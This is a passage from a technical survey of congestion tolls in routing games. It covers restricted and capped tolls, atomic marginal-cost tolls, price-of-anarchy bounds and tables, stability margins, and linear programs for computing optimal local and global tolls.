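If the network has no loops, meaning that no sequence of one-way roads leads back to its start, the designer can always choose tolls that never pay drivers. With loops, such tolls may not exist. In a counterexample by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, two one-way links join the same pair of junctions in opposite directions. The optimum uses one link at low demand and the other at high demand, and the condition requires the two tolls to add up to −3/2, so at least one must be a payment to drivers. If all traffic has the same origin and destination, the designer can still choose tolls that never lose money overall.

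### When only some roads can have a toll

Marginal-cost tolls reach the optimum if the designer can charge on every road. In practice, the law may forbid tolls on some roads, or toll equipment may be too expensive to install everywhere. Hoefer, Olbrich and Skopalik, in *Taxing Subnetworks*, study the case where only a given subset of roads can have tolls.

One example has three parallel roads with delays x + 1, x and x, and only road 3 can have a toll. The demand is 1 + √3/2, or about 1.866. Without tolls, drivers split evenly between roads 2 and 3 and leave road 1 empty.

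| Toll | Load on road 1 | Load on road 2 | Load on road 3 | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 1.741 |
| Fixed toll of 0.134 on road 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.866 | 1.750 |
| Fixed toll of 0.25 on road 3 | 0.039 | 1.039 | 0.789 | 1.741 |
| Marginal-cost toll on road 3 only | 0.146 | 1.146 | 0.573 | 1.811 |
| Marginal-cost tolls on all three roads | 0.289 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 1.616 |

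A small toll on road 3 only moves drivers to the equally congested road 2, which raises the total delay. When the toll exceeds 0.134, some drivers start to use road 1 and the total delay falls, but never below its value without a toll. Tolls on all three roads would cut the total delay by about 7 per cent. The marginal-cost toll on road 3 alone is worse than no toll, because it charges drivers for the delay they cause on road 3 but not for the delay they cause after moving to road 2. A local formula cannot correct for this, because the right toll for a road depends on which other roads have tolls.

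The example also shows why the best toll is hard to find. Tolls of 0 and 0.25 are equally good, and everything between them is worse. A designer who raises the toll slightly and sees delay increase cannot tell from this what a larger increase would do. Hoefer and colleagues join many small networks like this one in a chain. Each link has two good tolls, zero and aᵢ, and a second group of drivers chooses good routes only if the tolls along the chain add up to exactly half the sum of all the aᵢ. Finding such tolls means dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard. Computing the best tolls is therefore NP-hard even with only two origin-destination pairs and affine costs.

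For parallel roads with affine costs, Hoefer and colleagues give an efficient method. All the toll-free roads in use must have the same delay, L. A toll can only deter drivers, so no tollable road in use can be slower than L, and its toll is L minus its delay. The designer then only has to decide how much traffic to leave on the toll-free roads, by checking a limited number of combinations of roads in use.

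In *Computing Network Tolls with Support Constraints*, Harks, Kleinert and colleagues (2015) extend the method for parallel roads to a wider range of cost functions and test approximate methods on eight street networks, the largest with 6,334 road segments. They start with the marginal-cost tolls at the optimum, compute the resulting equilibrium, then raise tolls on tollable roads with too much traffic and lower them on those with too little. With 25 tolled roads, the excess of total travel time over the optimum fell by at least 35 per cent on every network and by more than 70 per cent on all but two. On the 523-segment network of Berlin's Friedrichshain district, the excess fell from 9.4 to about 0.2 per cent.

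These results depend on choosing the right roads. Harks and colleagues picked the roads with the highest marginal costs among those carrying more traffic than at the optimum. When they instead picked 25 roads in Friedrichshain at random, the excess was still 8.5 per cent on average. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a constant factor of the best choice of roads. The good results on real street networks are therefore not guaranteed in other cities, but they are better evidence about ordinary cities than the worst case is.

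A designer may instead look for the fewest tolled roads that still achieve the optimum. In Braess's network, one is enough. Basu, Lianeas and Nikolova (2015), in *New Complexity Results and Algorithms for the Minimum Tollbooth Problem*, show that getting within about 14 per cent of the smallest number is NP-hard in general. They solve the problem exactly for series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side. *The Minimum Tollbooth Problem in Atomic Network Congestion Games with Unsplittable Flows* (2019) gives an efficient method for these networks when each player adds a whole unit of load.

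### When tolls have a ceiling

A road authority may be allowed to charge on every road, but only up to a limit. Bonifaci, Salek and Schäfer (2010), in *On the Efficiency of Restricted Tolls in Non-atomic Network Routing Games*, give each road e its own ceiling θₑ and require 0 ≤ τₑ ≤ θₑ. A road with a ceiling of zero cannot be tolled, so the model also covers the case where only some roads can have tolls. They show how to compute the best tolls efficiently for parallel roads with affine costs.

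In *Computing Optimal Tolls with Arc Restrictions and Heterogeneous Players*, Jelinek, Klaas and Schäfer (2014) show that this problem is NP-hard if drivers differ in price sensitivity, even with affine costs and a single origin and destination. It is also NP-hard if atomic players differ in size, even on parallel roads. For atomic players of equal size and equal sensitivity, they give an efficient method on parallel roads.

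The loss from a ceiling can be modest. Ferguson and colleagues consider local tolls of at most β times the road's current delay. For affine costs and β below 1, the best such toll is βax, a scaled-down marginal-cost toll, and the price of anarchy is

4/(3 + 2β − β²).

The worst-case ratio is 4/3 with no toll and 1 with β = 1. At β = 1/2 it is about 1.067, so half the toll removes four fifths of the worst-case excess. Pigou's roads reach the ratio of 1.067 at a demand of 2/3. A designer who may also pay drivers up to half their delay can reach the optimum, because the payment of b/2 is within that limit.

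A cap on tolls loses more efficiency where delay rises more steeply with traffic, as in the earlier example of a capped toll on a road with delay x⁴. Bonifaci and colleagues find that restricted tolls can still reduce the price of anarchy significantly if the limits are not too severe on the roads where delay rises most steeply.

### What favours each choice

The choice often depends mainly on what data is available. Chiu and Ferguson (2025) point out that toll designers rarely know the full system and have to estimate it from imperfect data. This favours local schemes, because a global one may need the origin and destination of every trip, data that is hard to collect and that drivers may want to keep private.

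With the marginal-cost toll, the designer also doesn't need to compute the optimal flow. When a road is built or closed, the toll rules on all the other roads stay the same under a local scheme. For atomic players, too, local tolls can perform nearly as well as global ones. With affine costs, the best local toll guarantees a ratio of 2.012, compared with 2 for a known global toll.

The case for global information is strongest when the conditions behind the local formula fail. A toll that uses it can treat two identical roads differently when their total delay is not convex, and can account for untolled roads. Global information also matters because, as Brown and Marden prove in *Avoiding Perverse Incentives in Affine Congestion Games*, when some drivers ignore tolls, every local toll that changes traffic at all makes some network worse.

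Fixed tolls are easier to post and to understand. A driver can learn the price once and plan around it, while a load-dependent price has to reach drivers before they choose a route. Load-dependent pricing is feasible on a single road. Harks and colleagues describe a fast lane near Tel Aviv where the toll varies with the lane's traffic to keep it moving at 70 kilometres an hour. Where that is impractical, a timetable of fixed tolls is a reasonable compromise if demand follows a regular daily pattern. On the roads with delays x² and x, the designer could charge 0.5 in rush hour, when demand is 2.5, and 0.04 at night, when demand is 0.4. The timetable would still charge 0.5 on a public holiday, when the roads are nearly empty, unless someone changed it.

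## Charging players who each add a whole unit of load

The toll xℓ′(x) treats a driver's own car as negligible. In an atomic game every player adds a whole unit to the load, so the externality is a difference between two delays, not a slope. Suppose x players use a resource. If one of them left, the delay of each of the other x − 1 would drop from ℓ(x) to ℓ(x − 1). The atomic marginal-cost toll charges each player for that difference:

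τ(x) = (x − 1)(ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)).

A lone user pays nothing, and on a resource with cost ax + b the toll is a(x − 1).

The toll can make the optimum the only equilibrium, as it does in the atomic version of Pigou's roads with four drivers and a constant delay of 4 on road 2. An even split is optimal, but without a toll, three or four drivers take road 1 in equilibrium. With the toll, each driver on road 1 faces a delay plus toll of x + (x − 1) = 2x − 1, where x is the number of drivers on that road. If three drivers use road 1, each faces a total of 5 and would rather move to road 2. If only one does, a driver on road 2 can reduce their total from 4 to 3 by joining.

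The nonatomic formula would be slightly wrong here. It gives a toll of x on road 1, which also charges drivers for the delay they cause themselves. With that toll, one driver on road 1 and three on road 2 would also be an equilibrium, because a driver on road 2 would bear a total cost of 4 on either road. The social cost would then be 13 instead of 12.

### Why the optimum is always an equilibrium

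Consider what the kth user of a resource bears, delay and toll together:

ℓ(k) + (k − 1)(ℓ(k) − ℓ(k − 1)) = kℓ(k) − (k − 1)ℓ(k − 1).

The kth user's delay plus toll equals the amount by which their arrival raises the resource's total delay. Rosenthal's potential adds up these amounts for k from 1 to x, and the intermediate terms cancel, leaving xℓ(x), the resource's total delay with x users. Summed over all resources, the potential of the tolled game is therefore the social cost. When a player switches, their delay plus toll changes by the same amount as the total delay of all players.

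An allocation with the lowest social cost therefore has the lowest potential, so it is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. Unlike the nonatomic proof, this argument doesn't require xℓ(x) to be convex. Meir and Parkes, in *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?*, trace the result to a 2007 paper by William Sandholm and an unpublished 2008 report by Singh, and remark that several researchers who later wrote about tolls seem unaware of it. For affine costs, the toll lowers the price of stability from about 1.577 to 1. If a navigation service can put everyone on the optimal plan, the toll ensures that no driver can gain by switching routes alone.

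By the same identity, a tolled equilibrium is any state in which no single player's switch lowers the social cost. The weakness of these tolls is that two players switching together might still lower it a great deal.

### Two players who get stuck

One example has two players and six resources, e₁, e₂, p₁, q₁, p₂ and q₂, each with cost x. Player 1 can use e₁ alone (the short option) or e₂, p₁ and q₁ together (the long option). Player 2 can use e₂ alone or e₁, p₂ and q₂ together. With the toll, a player bears 1 on a resource no one else uses and 3 on one they share.

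| Player 1 | Player 2 | Delays | Delays plus tolls | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | **2** |
| Short | Long | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 6 |
| Long | Short | 4 and 2 | 5 and 3 | 6 |
| Long | Long | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | **6** |

Without tolls, the only equilibrium is for both players to take the short option. If both are on the long one, either can cut their delay from 3 to 2 by switching, and the other then switches too, cutting theirs from 4 to 1. With the toll, the first player to switch would face a combined delay and toll of 3 both before and after switching, so neither has a reason to switch. Both taking the long option is now an equilibrium, with a social cost of 6, three times the optimum of 2. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* presents the example, with the same social costs, as a road network in which two drivers from different origins share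 a destination.

The toll is calculated correctly. A player who returns to the short option saves one unit of delay and adds one unit to the other player's delay, so the total doesn't change. The move is valuable because of how the other player would respond, which the toll doesn't include. Without tolls, players reach the optimum here because they ignore the delay they impose on each other in the moves leading to it.

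Neither equilibrium raises any revenue, because every resource in use has exactly one user and so all the tolls are zero. A designer therefore could not tell the good equilibrium from the bad one by revenue alone.

In other games the bad equilibrium exists before tolls, and the toll fails to remove it. Meir and Parkes give an example with three parallel links: a, where the delay is always 2, and b and c, where it equals the number of users. Player 1 may use a or b, player 2 may use b or c, and player 3 may use only c. The optimum puts each player on a separate link, for a total delay of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If player 1 takes b and the others share c, the total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Player 1 won't move from b to the slower a, and player 2 gains nothing by moving to b, which would then also have two users. This remains an equilibrium under any local scheme that charges a lone user nothing, because such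 a scheme applies the same toll rule to b and c.

The toll can strengthen a bad equilibrium. Without it, in the triangle network with a ratio of 5/2, all four players are indifferent between the detour and the direct road when everyone detours. With the toll, the two players who start at u strictly prefer the detour, because their delay plus toll is 4 on the detour and would be 5 on the direct road. The other two remain indifferent, with a total of 3 either way. The social cost of this equilibrium is still 10, compared with an optimum of 4.

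### The worst case with and without the toll

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* computes the price of anarchy exactly for polynomial costs with nonnegative coefficients:

| Highest power in the cost functions | Price of anarchy without tolls | Price of anarchy with the marginal-cost toll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 |

The marginal-cost toll raises the worst case by a fifth for affine costs and by more than a third for quadratic and cubic ones. Local tolls designed to minimise the worst case do much better, but the marginal-cost toll was not designed for that. The same figures bound the average cost when players randomise or learn from past play, as long as no player could have done better on average by sticking to one fixed choice.

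Charging only part of the toll does not avoid the problem. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study players who give weight 1 − α to their own cost and weight α to the social cost. A selfish player who pays a share α of the marginal-cost toll has exactly the same incentives, because the full toll turns the change in a player's own cost into the change in social cost. For affine costs, the price of anarchy is

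(5 + 4α)/(2 + α),

a formula that Chen and colleagues credit to Caragiannis and others. It rises steadily from 5/2 with no toll to 3 with the full toll. Chen and colleagues also show that the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1. Half the toll therefore gives a worst-case ratio of 2.8 and guarantees an equilibrium within a third of the optimum. Each increase in the share charged improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium and weakens the one for the worst.

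The worst game behind these figures need not be the same at each value of α, but Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, finds that even within a single game, inefficient equilibria may appear only once players give enough weight to the social cost. Milchtaich's slides of the same title contain a three-player example, which can be written with six resources. Resources h₁, h₂ and h₃ each cost 1.5x, and g₁, g₂ and g₃ each cost x. Player i's short route is hᵢ and gᵢ, and the long route is the other two h's and the next player's g. The social cost is 7.5 if everyone takes the short route and 21 if everyone takes the long one. When everyone is on the long route and pays a share r of the toll, each player bears 7 + 3r and would bear 6.5 + 4r after switching alone to the short route. Everyone taking the long route is therefore an equilibrium only when r is at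 least 1/2.

### Why the ratio cannot exceed 3 for affine costs

The upper bound comes from comparing a tolled equilibrium with the optimum one resource at a time. Let u be the number of players on a resource at the equilibrium and v the number in the optimum, and suppose first that every cost function is x. Each current user bears 2u − 1, and a player who switched to the resource would bear 2u + 1. No player gains by switching to their optimal choice. Adding up these conditions over the players gives

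Σ u(2u − 1) ≤ Σ v(2u + 1),

where the sums run over resources. The left side includes tolls, but the social cost at equilibrium is only Σ u². Moving the left side across and adding Σ u² to both sides gives

Σ u² ≤ Σ [v(2u + 1) − u(2u − 1) + u²] = Σ [2uv + v − u² + u].

It remains to show that the last bracket is never more than 3v². The difference factors neatly:

3v² − (2uv + v − u² + u) = (u − v)(u − v − 1) + 2v(v − 1).

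Each term on the right contains a product of two consecutive whole numbers, which cannot be negative, so the social cost at equilibrium is at most 3 Σ v², three times the optimum. A slope other than 1 multiplies both sides by the same factor. A constant delay b adds no toll and contributes bv to the bound, within the 3bv allowed. The two-player game shows that 3 cannot be lowered.

Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, call an inequality of this kind generalised smoothness. Price-of-anarchy proofs had often relied on an older smoothness condition, which works well when the social cost equals the sum of the players' costs. With tolls the two differ, and the older method discards the tolls that players pay at equilibrium. Here it cannot prove a bound better than 17/3. Keeping the tolls in the calculation lowers the bound to 3.

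### Games in which every tolled equilibrium is optimal

The four drivers on Pigou's roads had no bad equilibrium. Meir and Parkes note that this holds whenever all players choose among the same parallel links. If xℓ(x) is convex, then in any allocation on such links that costs more than the optimum, some player can lower the total cost by switching links. The three-link example has a bad equilibrium because the players have different links open to them, and player 2 can't take the link that needs filling.

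Milchtaich gives a more general condition, called flow monotonicity, under which every equilibrium minimises the potential. The toll makes the potential equal to the social cost, so these equilibria are optimal. The condition concerns which bundles of resources players may choose, not the cost functions. When players share one origin and destination, it restricts the shape of the network, so a designer could check it from a map without measuring traffic.

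It also matters that a single driver cannot split a trip between routes. In another of Milchtaich's three-player examples, each player ships one unit of goods and, like a firm with a fleet of lorries, can divide it between a short and a long route. The social cost at equilibrium is about 9.69 when the players are selfish. It falls as they give more weight to the social cost and reaches the optimum of 9 when that weight is 1/3. Milchtaich proves that with affine costs and divisible loads, giving more weight to the social cost never raises it at equilibrium.

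### Many players on the same roads

Meir and Parkes prove a much more encouraging result for large populations. They fix a network and its cost functions, then increase the number of players n while shrinking each player's effect, so that a road with x players has cost ℓ(x/n). If xℓ(x) is convex, then for any δ > 0, once n is large enough, the cost of every tolled equilibrium is at most 1 + δ times the optimum.

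The proof treats each player as negligible and then bounds the error. If one more player raises the cost of a road by at most ε, the error is at most ε per player and road, or nε times the number of roads in total. As n grows, the social cost grows in proportion to n, while ε tends to zero because the cost functions are continuous. The error therefore becomes a vanishing fraction of the social cost, and the nonatomic guarantee holds in the limit.

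The two-player game shows how quickly this can happen. Replace each player with a group of k smaller ones with the same two options, and let a resource with x users cost x/k. The tolled game then has two kinds of equilibrium. Either everybody takes the short option, or exactly one player from each group takes the long one. The social cost of the worse equilibrium is 1 + 2/k² times the optimum.

| Players in each group | Worst tolled equilibrium ÷ optimum |
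|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.02 |

Both results hold because the price of anarchy allows the network to change with the number of players, while Meir and Parkes keep the network fixed as that number grows. A thousand separate copies of the two-player game have two thousand players, and if every pair is in the inefficient equilibrium, the social cost is still three times the optimum. No resource in that game ever has more than two users, so one player's arrival can always double the load. Fixing the network rules out this kind of example.

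A large total population is therefore not enough by itself. The convergence result is more relevant to a city's main roads at rush hour, where thousands of drivers share each stretch. The worst case is more relevant when a few companies book slots on shared machines, or when drones choose among narrow corridors. Meir and Parkes do not give a formula for the population size needed, which depends on the network and on how sharply costs rise.

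### How fragile the bad equilibria are

In September 2026, Hill and colleagues proved that under linear local tolls, players are indifferent in games that attain the worst ratio. A toll is linear if adding or scaling cost functions adds or scales their tolls in the same way. The marginal-cost toll is linear, and the two-player game fits the theorem, since each player bears 3 whichever option they take.

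To study less extreme cases, Hill and colleagues use the stability margin. Let a be a worst equilibrium, let a* be an optimal allocation, and let Jᵢ be player i's delay plus toll. The margin is

S = Σᵢ [Jᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(a)] ÷ SC(a),

with the largest value taken if there are several such allocations. It measures how much the players would lose in total if each considered switching alone to their optimal choice, as a fraction of the social cost. A margin of zero means that all of them are indifferent.

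Hill and colleagues bound the price of anarchy at each margin with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are all linear. They ran it for eight players and cubic costs, both without tolls and with three kinds of local toll including the marginal-cost one. In every case the bound fell as the margin grew. For affine costs and the marginal-cost toll, the proof of the bound of 3 gives a simple formula for the trade-off. A margin of S adds S times the social cost to the left side of the comparison, so the ratio is at most

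3/(1 + S).

An equilibrium close to three times the optimum must therefore have players who are nearly indifferent. For example, a ratio of 2.9 requires a margin below 0.035.

Hill and colleagues expect worst-case equilibria to be rare because exact indifference requires finely tuned costs. They also think that picking at random among ties would help players escape, and research on learning supports this view. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard untolled games that reach 5/2, including the triangle. It proves that when players choose with probabilities, the bad equilibrium is a saddle point of the potential, or even a maximum. For almost any starting point, players who gradually shift towards lower-cost options will move away from that equilibrium. A small change to the costs can make the bad equilibrium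 strict, but Piliouras and colleagues argue that very few starting points then lead to it.

The tolled two-player game behaves the same way. Adding a private stretch with a constant delay of d to each player's short option makes the long option strictly better when the other player also takes the long option. Each player now takes the short option with some probability and adjusts that probability in proportion to the expected saving. Player 1 prefers the short option whenever player 2 takes it with a probability above d/4. The last column below gives the share of starting probabilities from which the players end up in the bad equilibrium.

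| Added delay d | Optimal social cost | Bad equilibrium ÷ optimum | Stability margin | Starts that lead to the bad equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.73 | 0.033 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.167 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.333 | 12.5% |

In this game, the worse the bad equilibrium is relative to the optimum, the less often gradual learning reaches it. But learning still reaches an equilibrium with twice the optimal cost from about 3 per cent of starting points, and the players there strictly prefer their current choices to the alternatives.

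The tolled triangle is a stronger warning. When everyone detours, the two players who start at u would each lose 1 by going direct, and the other two would lose nothing. The margin is 2/10 = 0.2 and the ratio is 2.5, which equals the upper bound 3/(1 + S). Having the two indifferent players choose at random may not help either. Suppose each goes direct 40 per cent of the time. If the players from u respond to average costs, they still prefer their detours, and the expected social cost is still 10. They would switch only if the other two went direct at least half the time.

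So the theorem makes an exact ratio of 3 look unlikely in practice, but it doesn't show how often ratios of 2 or 2.5 occur. Estimating that would require a distribution over real networks and some account of where play begins, and the stability margin provides neither. The starting point can decide the outcome. If the designer introduces the toll while both players in the two-player game are on their short options, they will stay there, because switching would raise what each bears from 1 to 5. But suppose a faulty navigation update sends both the long way for a week. Once the fault was fixed, either player would have a reason to switch back if there were no toll, but with the toll neither gains by switching back first.

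## Computing a toll that guards against the worst equilibrium

The marginal-cost toll makes the optimum an equilibrium, but players can still settle in another equilibrium with three times the optimum's cost. A designer who cannot steer players towards the good equilibrium may prefer a toll that keeps the cost of the worst one as low as possible. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Dario Paccagnan, Rahul Chandan, Bryce Ferguson and Jason Marden show how to compute the best local toll for this purpose with a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. They solved it for 100 players.

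### The program for a single cost function

Suppose first that every resource has the same cost function b. The designer chooses the numbers f(1), f(2), …, f(n), where f(k) is the delay plus toll that each player bears when k players share a resource. The toll at that load is f(k) − b(k). The program has one more unknown, ρ, and requires the optimum to cost at least ρ times as much as any equilibrium. The price of anarchy is then 1/ρ, so the designer wants the largest possible ρ.

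Each constraint covers one way in which players might use a resource. Let u be the number of users at equilibrium, v the number in the optimum, and w the number who use it in both. The program requires

v b(v) − ρ u b(u) + (u − w) f(u) − (v − w) f(u + 1) ≥ 0

for every combination that n players can produce.

The first two terms compare the resource's total delay in the optimum with ρ times its total delay at equilibrium. The last two terms describe the effect of each player switching alone to their optimal choice. On this resource, u − w players would stop bearing f(u), and v − w players would start bearing f(u + 1). Nothing would change for the w players who use it either way.

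At equilibrium nobody gains by such a switch, so the last two terms sum to at most zero over all resources. But the whole expression is never negative, so the first two terms must sum to at least zero. Therefore ρ times the equilibrium cost is at most the optimal cost.

This shows that the guarantee holds. The dual program, a second linear program with the same optimal value, can be used to show that the guarantee is the best possible. Hill and colleagues use a version of the dual in their work on the stability margin. The unknowns in the dual are the quantities of each kind of resource in a game. Its solution is the mix with the lowest optimal cost when the equilibrium cost is 1, and this mix describes how to construct the worst game.

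### Two players, by hand

With two players and b(x) = x, only three constraints bind:

| Users at equilibrium (u) | Users in the optimum (v) | Users in both (w) | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − f(1) ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − ρ + f(1) − f(2) ≥ 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 4ρ + f(2) ≥ 0 |

Adding the three inequalities cancels f(1) and f(2) and leaves 3 − 5ρ ≥ 0, so ρ is at most 3/5. It reaches this value when all three hold with equality, which gives f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 1.4. The price of anarchy is then 5/3, compared with 2 for two players without a toll and 3 with the marginal-cost toll.

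The same three rows yield a game that no local toll can improve. It has six resources, each with cost x, and two choices for each player:

| | Bad choice | Good choice |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | q₁, s₁, s₂ | p₁, q₂, s₁ |
| Player 2 | q₂, s₁, s₂ | p₂, q₁, s₂ |

If both players make the bad choice, each bears f(1) + 2f(2). A player who switched alone would have one resource to themselves and share two, so they would bear the same amount. Both players are therefore indifferent, as the theorem of Hill and colleagues requires. This holds for any f, and a local scheme must apply the same f to all six resources because they have the same cost function, so the bad choices are an equilibrium under every local toll. Their total delay is 10, compared with 6 for the good choices, a ratio of 5/3.

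### Why the two-player toll falls with load

With f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 1.4, a lone user pays nothing and two users each receive 0.6. A designer who doesn't want to pay players can multiply f by a positive number, which leaves their choices unchanged. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* shows that multiplying by the price of anarchy always removes the payments to players. Here the price of anarchy is 5/3, so the scaled values are 5/3 for a lone user and 7/3 for each of two. Subtracting the delays of 1 and 2 leaves a toll of 2/3 for a lone user and 1/3 for each of two.

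Players respond to how much more they bear, tolls included, when they share a resource than when they use it alone. Sharing doubles what they bear without tolls and triples it with the marginal-cost toll. Atomic players can be too reluctant to share, and the marginal-cost toll makes them more so. To lower the ratio to 1.4, the new toll must charge lone users more than users who share, even though a toll that falls as a resource gets busier looks perverse.

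In the two-player game of the previous section, the marginal-cost toll could keep both players on their long options. With the new toll, each would bear 3 × 5/3 = 5 on the long option. A player who switched alone to the short option would share one resource and bear only 7/3, so neither would stay. The only equilibrium is for both to take the short option.

Lowering the ratio further would be a mistake. If players bore the same amount whether or not they shared a resource, they would crowd onto resources they should leave to others, and the price of anarchy would return to 2.

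With more players the toll no longer falls. For linear costs the program has a convenient step-by-step solution. When the number of players is large, each early value of f follows from the one before it:

f(u + 1) = the smallest value, over v = 1, 2, …, of [u f(u) + v b(v) − ρ u b(u)] / v.

This is the program's constraint with w = 0, solved for f(u + 1). For b(x) = x, the best ρ is about 0.497, and f starts 1, 1.50, 2.02, 2.58. After rescaling, the toll is almost flat at first and then rises gently. A lone user pays 1.01, two users pay 1.02 each, three pay 1.06 each and four pay 1.19 each.

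These tolls also remove the all-detour equilibrium of the triangle network. When everyone detours, a driver who starts at u faces 5.04 in delay and tolls but would face only 4.06 by going direct. In the only remaining equilibrium, all four drivers go direct.

### Combining tolls for different cost functions

In practice, resources have different cost functions. Most of the literature builds these from a few simple ones, known as basis functions, by adding them with non-negative weights:

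ℓ(x) = α₁b₁(x) + α₂b₂(x) + … + αₘbₘ(x).

For affine costs the basis functions are 1 and x. For quadratic costs, x² joins them. The designer solves one program for each basis function and adds up the tolls with the same weights:

τ(x) = α₁τ₁(x) + α₂τ₂(x) + … + αₘτₘ(x).

This works because the constraint for ℓ is the weighted sum of the constraints for its parts. Each part has its own best ρ, and lowering ρ only makes a constraint easier to satisfy. All the constraints, and so their sum, hold at the smallest of these values. The whole class has the same price of anarchy as its worst basis function.

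A constant delay needs no toll, so with two players and a delay of ax + b, the toll is 2a/3 for a lone user and a/3 for each of two users. A designer can compute the tolls for the basis functions once and look them up in a table whenever a new resource opens.

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* shows that local rules that don't simply add up tolls can't do better than those that do. A resource with cost 3x + 2 is equivalent to five resources that players always use together, three with cost x and two with cost 1. Whatever a rule charges on the single resource, its total charge on the five is the sum of its tolls for x, x, x, 1 and 1, which is also what the additive version of the rule charges. Any game that is bad for the additive version therefore has a counterpart that is equally bad for the rule itself. Rescaling and a limiting argument extend this to weights that are not whole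 numbers.

### How good the guarantees are

The table compares the price of anarchy for the best tolls of each kind. The last column is for tolls that a computer can find efficiently.

| Highest power in the cost functions | No toll | Best fixed local toll | Best local toll | Best global toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |

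These figures hold for any number of players, although a computer can solve the program only for a finite number. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* extends the solution for 40 players by keeping the first 20 values of f and continuing them with a multiple of xᵈ, where d is the highest power. The guarantee for this extended toll agrees with the best possible guarantee for 40 players to about five decimal places. Adding players can only make the worst case worse, so the best possible guarantee that holds for any number of players lies between the two.

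The figure of 2.012 had already appeared in research on load balancing, where each player picks one of several identical machines. It is the price of anarchy there without tolls, and no non-negative local toll can lower it. Under any such toll, players in the known worst example face a cost of x + τ(x) on each machine instead of x, but the equilibrium and the optimum stay the same. So a very simple class of games, in which each player uses one resource and all resources have the same cost function, already sets the limit for local tolls. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* conjectures that the same is true for polynomial costs.

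In this comparison, local tolls do almost as well as global ones. The loss is under 1 per cent for linear costs, 2 per cent for quadratic and 4 per cent for cubic, and it grows as costs get steeper. With sixth powers, the guarantee is about 968 for the best local toll and 877 for the best global one, both of which are weak.

### Fixed local tolls

A fixed toll also makes players less reluctant to share a resource, because it adds the same amount whether or not the resource is busy. With two players and cost x, a toll of τ brings a user's total cost to 1 + τ alone and 2 + τ when sharing. At τ = 1.5, sharing costs 1.4 times as much as using the resource alone, so a fixed toll does as well as a load-dependent one.

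With more players, a single fixed toll cannot produce the right ratio at every load. For affine costs ax + b, the best fixed toll is a√3/2, or about 0.87a, and it gives a price of anarchy of 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.155. Ioannis Caragiannis, Christos Kaklamanis and Panagiotis Kanellopoulos found this figure in 2010. The fixed toll does only slightly worse than the best load-dependent toll, which is less surprising given how little the load-dependent toll varies at low loads.

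For a quadratic cost αx² + βx + γ, the best fixed toll is 3α and the price of anarchy is 16/3. A three-player game shows why the toll cannot be lower. The players share three resources with cost 2x², and each also has a private resource with cost x². Each player can use either two of the shared resources or the third shared resource and the private one. The options are arranged so that every shared resource has two users when everyone takes the first option.

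At that point each player has a delay of 2 × 8 = 16 and pays a toll of 2 × 6 = 12, for a total of 28. A player who switched alone would be the third user of the remaining shared resource, with a delay of 18 and a toll of 6, and the only user of the private one, with a delay of 1 and a toll of 3. The total would still be 28, so the players stay. Their total delay is 48, which is 16/3 times the total of 9 if everyone took the second option.

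A slightly higher toll would break this equilibrium. But *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* gives a similarly arranged eight-player game in which any toll above 3α leads to a ratio worse than 16/3. If the toll is below 3α, making the private resources cheaper in the three-player game again pushes the ratio above 16/3.

Fixed tolls do worse relative to load-dependent ones as costs get steeper. With sixth-power costs, the best fixed local toll has a price of anarchy of about 3,326, more than three times that of the best load-dependent toll but far below the 12,345 without tolls.

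These results are consistent with Brown and Marden's proof that every non-zero fixed local charge does harm in some nonatomic game. A fixed toll can lower the worst ratio over a class of games and still raise the ratio in some of those games.

### Global tolls

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos also designed a fixed global toll for linear costs that guarantees a ratio of 2 even if players randomise. Bilò and Vinci (2019), in *Dynamic taxes for polynomial congestion games*, extended this work to polynomial costs with tolls that depend on the load. Their rule starts from an allocation with the lowest social cost and guarantees a ratio of 5 for quadratic costs and 15 for cubic costs. Both groups conjectured that their tolls were the best possible. Paccagnan and Gairing proved this, and gave a method that covers a much wider range of cost functions and does not require the optimum.

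Their method begins with a plan in which players may split themselves between choices. If a player puts a share of 0.3 on a route, each resource on the route gets 0.3 units of planned load from that player. Let v be the total planned load on a resource. The plan minimises the sum over resources of

p(v) = E[P ℓ(P)],

where P is a random whole number that follows the Poisson distribution with mean v. This distribution describes how many of a large number of people turn up when each does so independently and with a small probability. The plan therefore counts what a resource would cost if players turned up at random, with v as the average number. For ℓ(x) = x, p(v) is v² + v, which exceeds the v² of a perfectly coordinated load. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently.

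The second step sets the delay plus toll on each resource so that, for every actual load x,

x f(x) − v f(x + 1) = x ℓ(x) − p(v).

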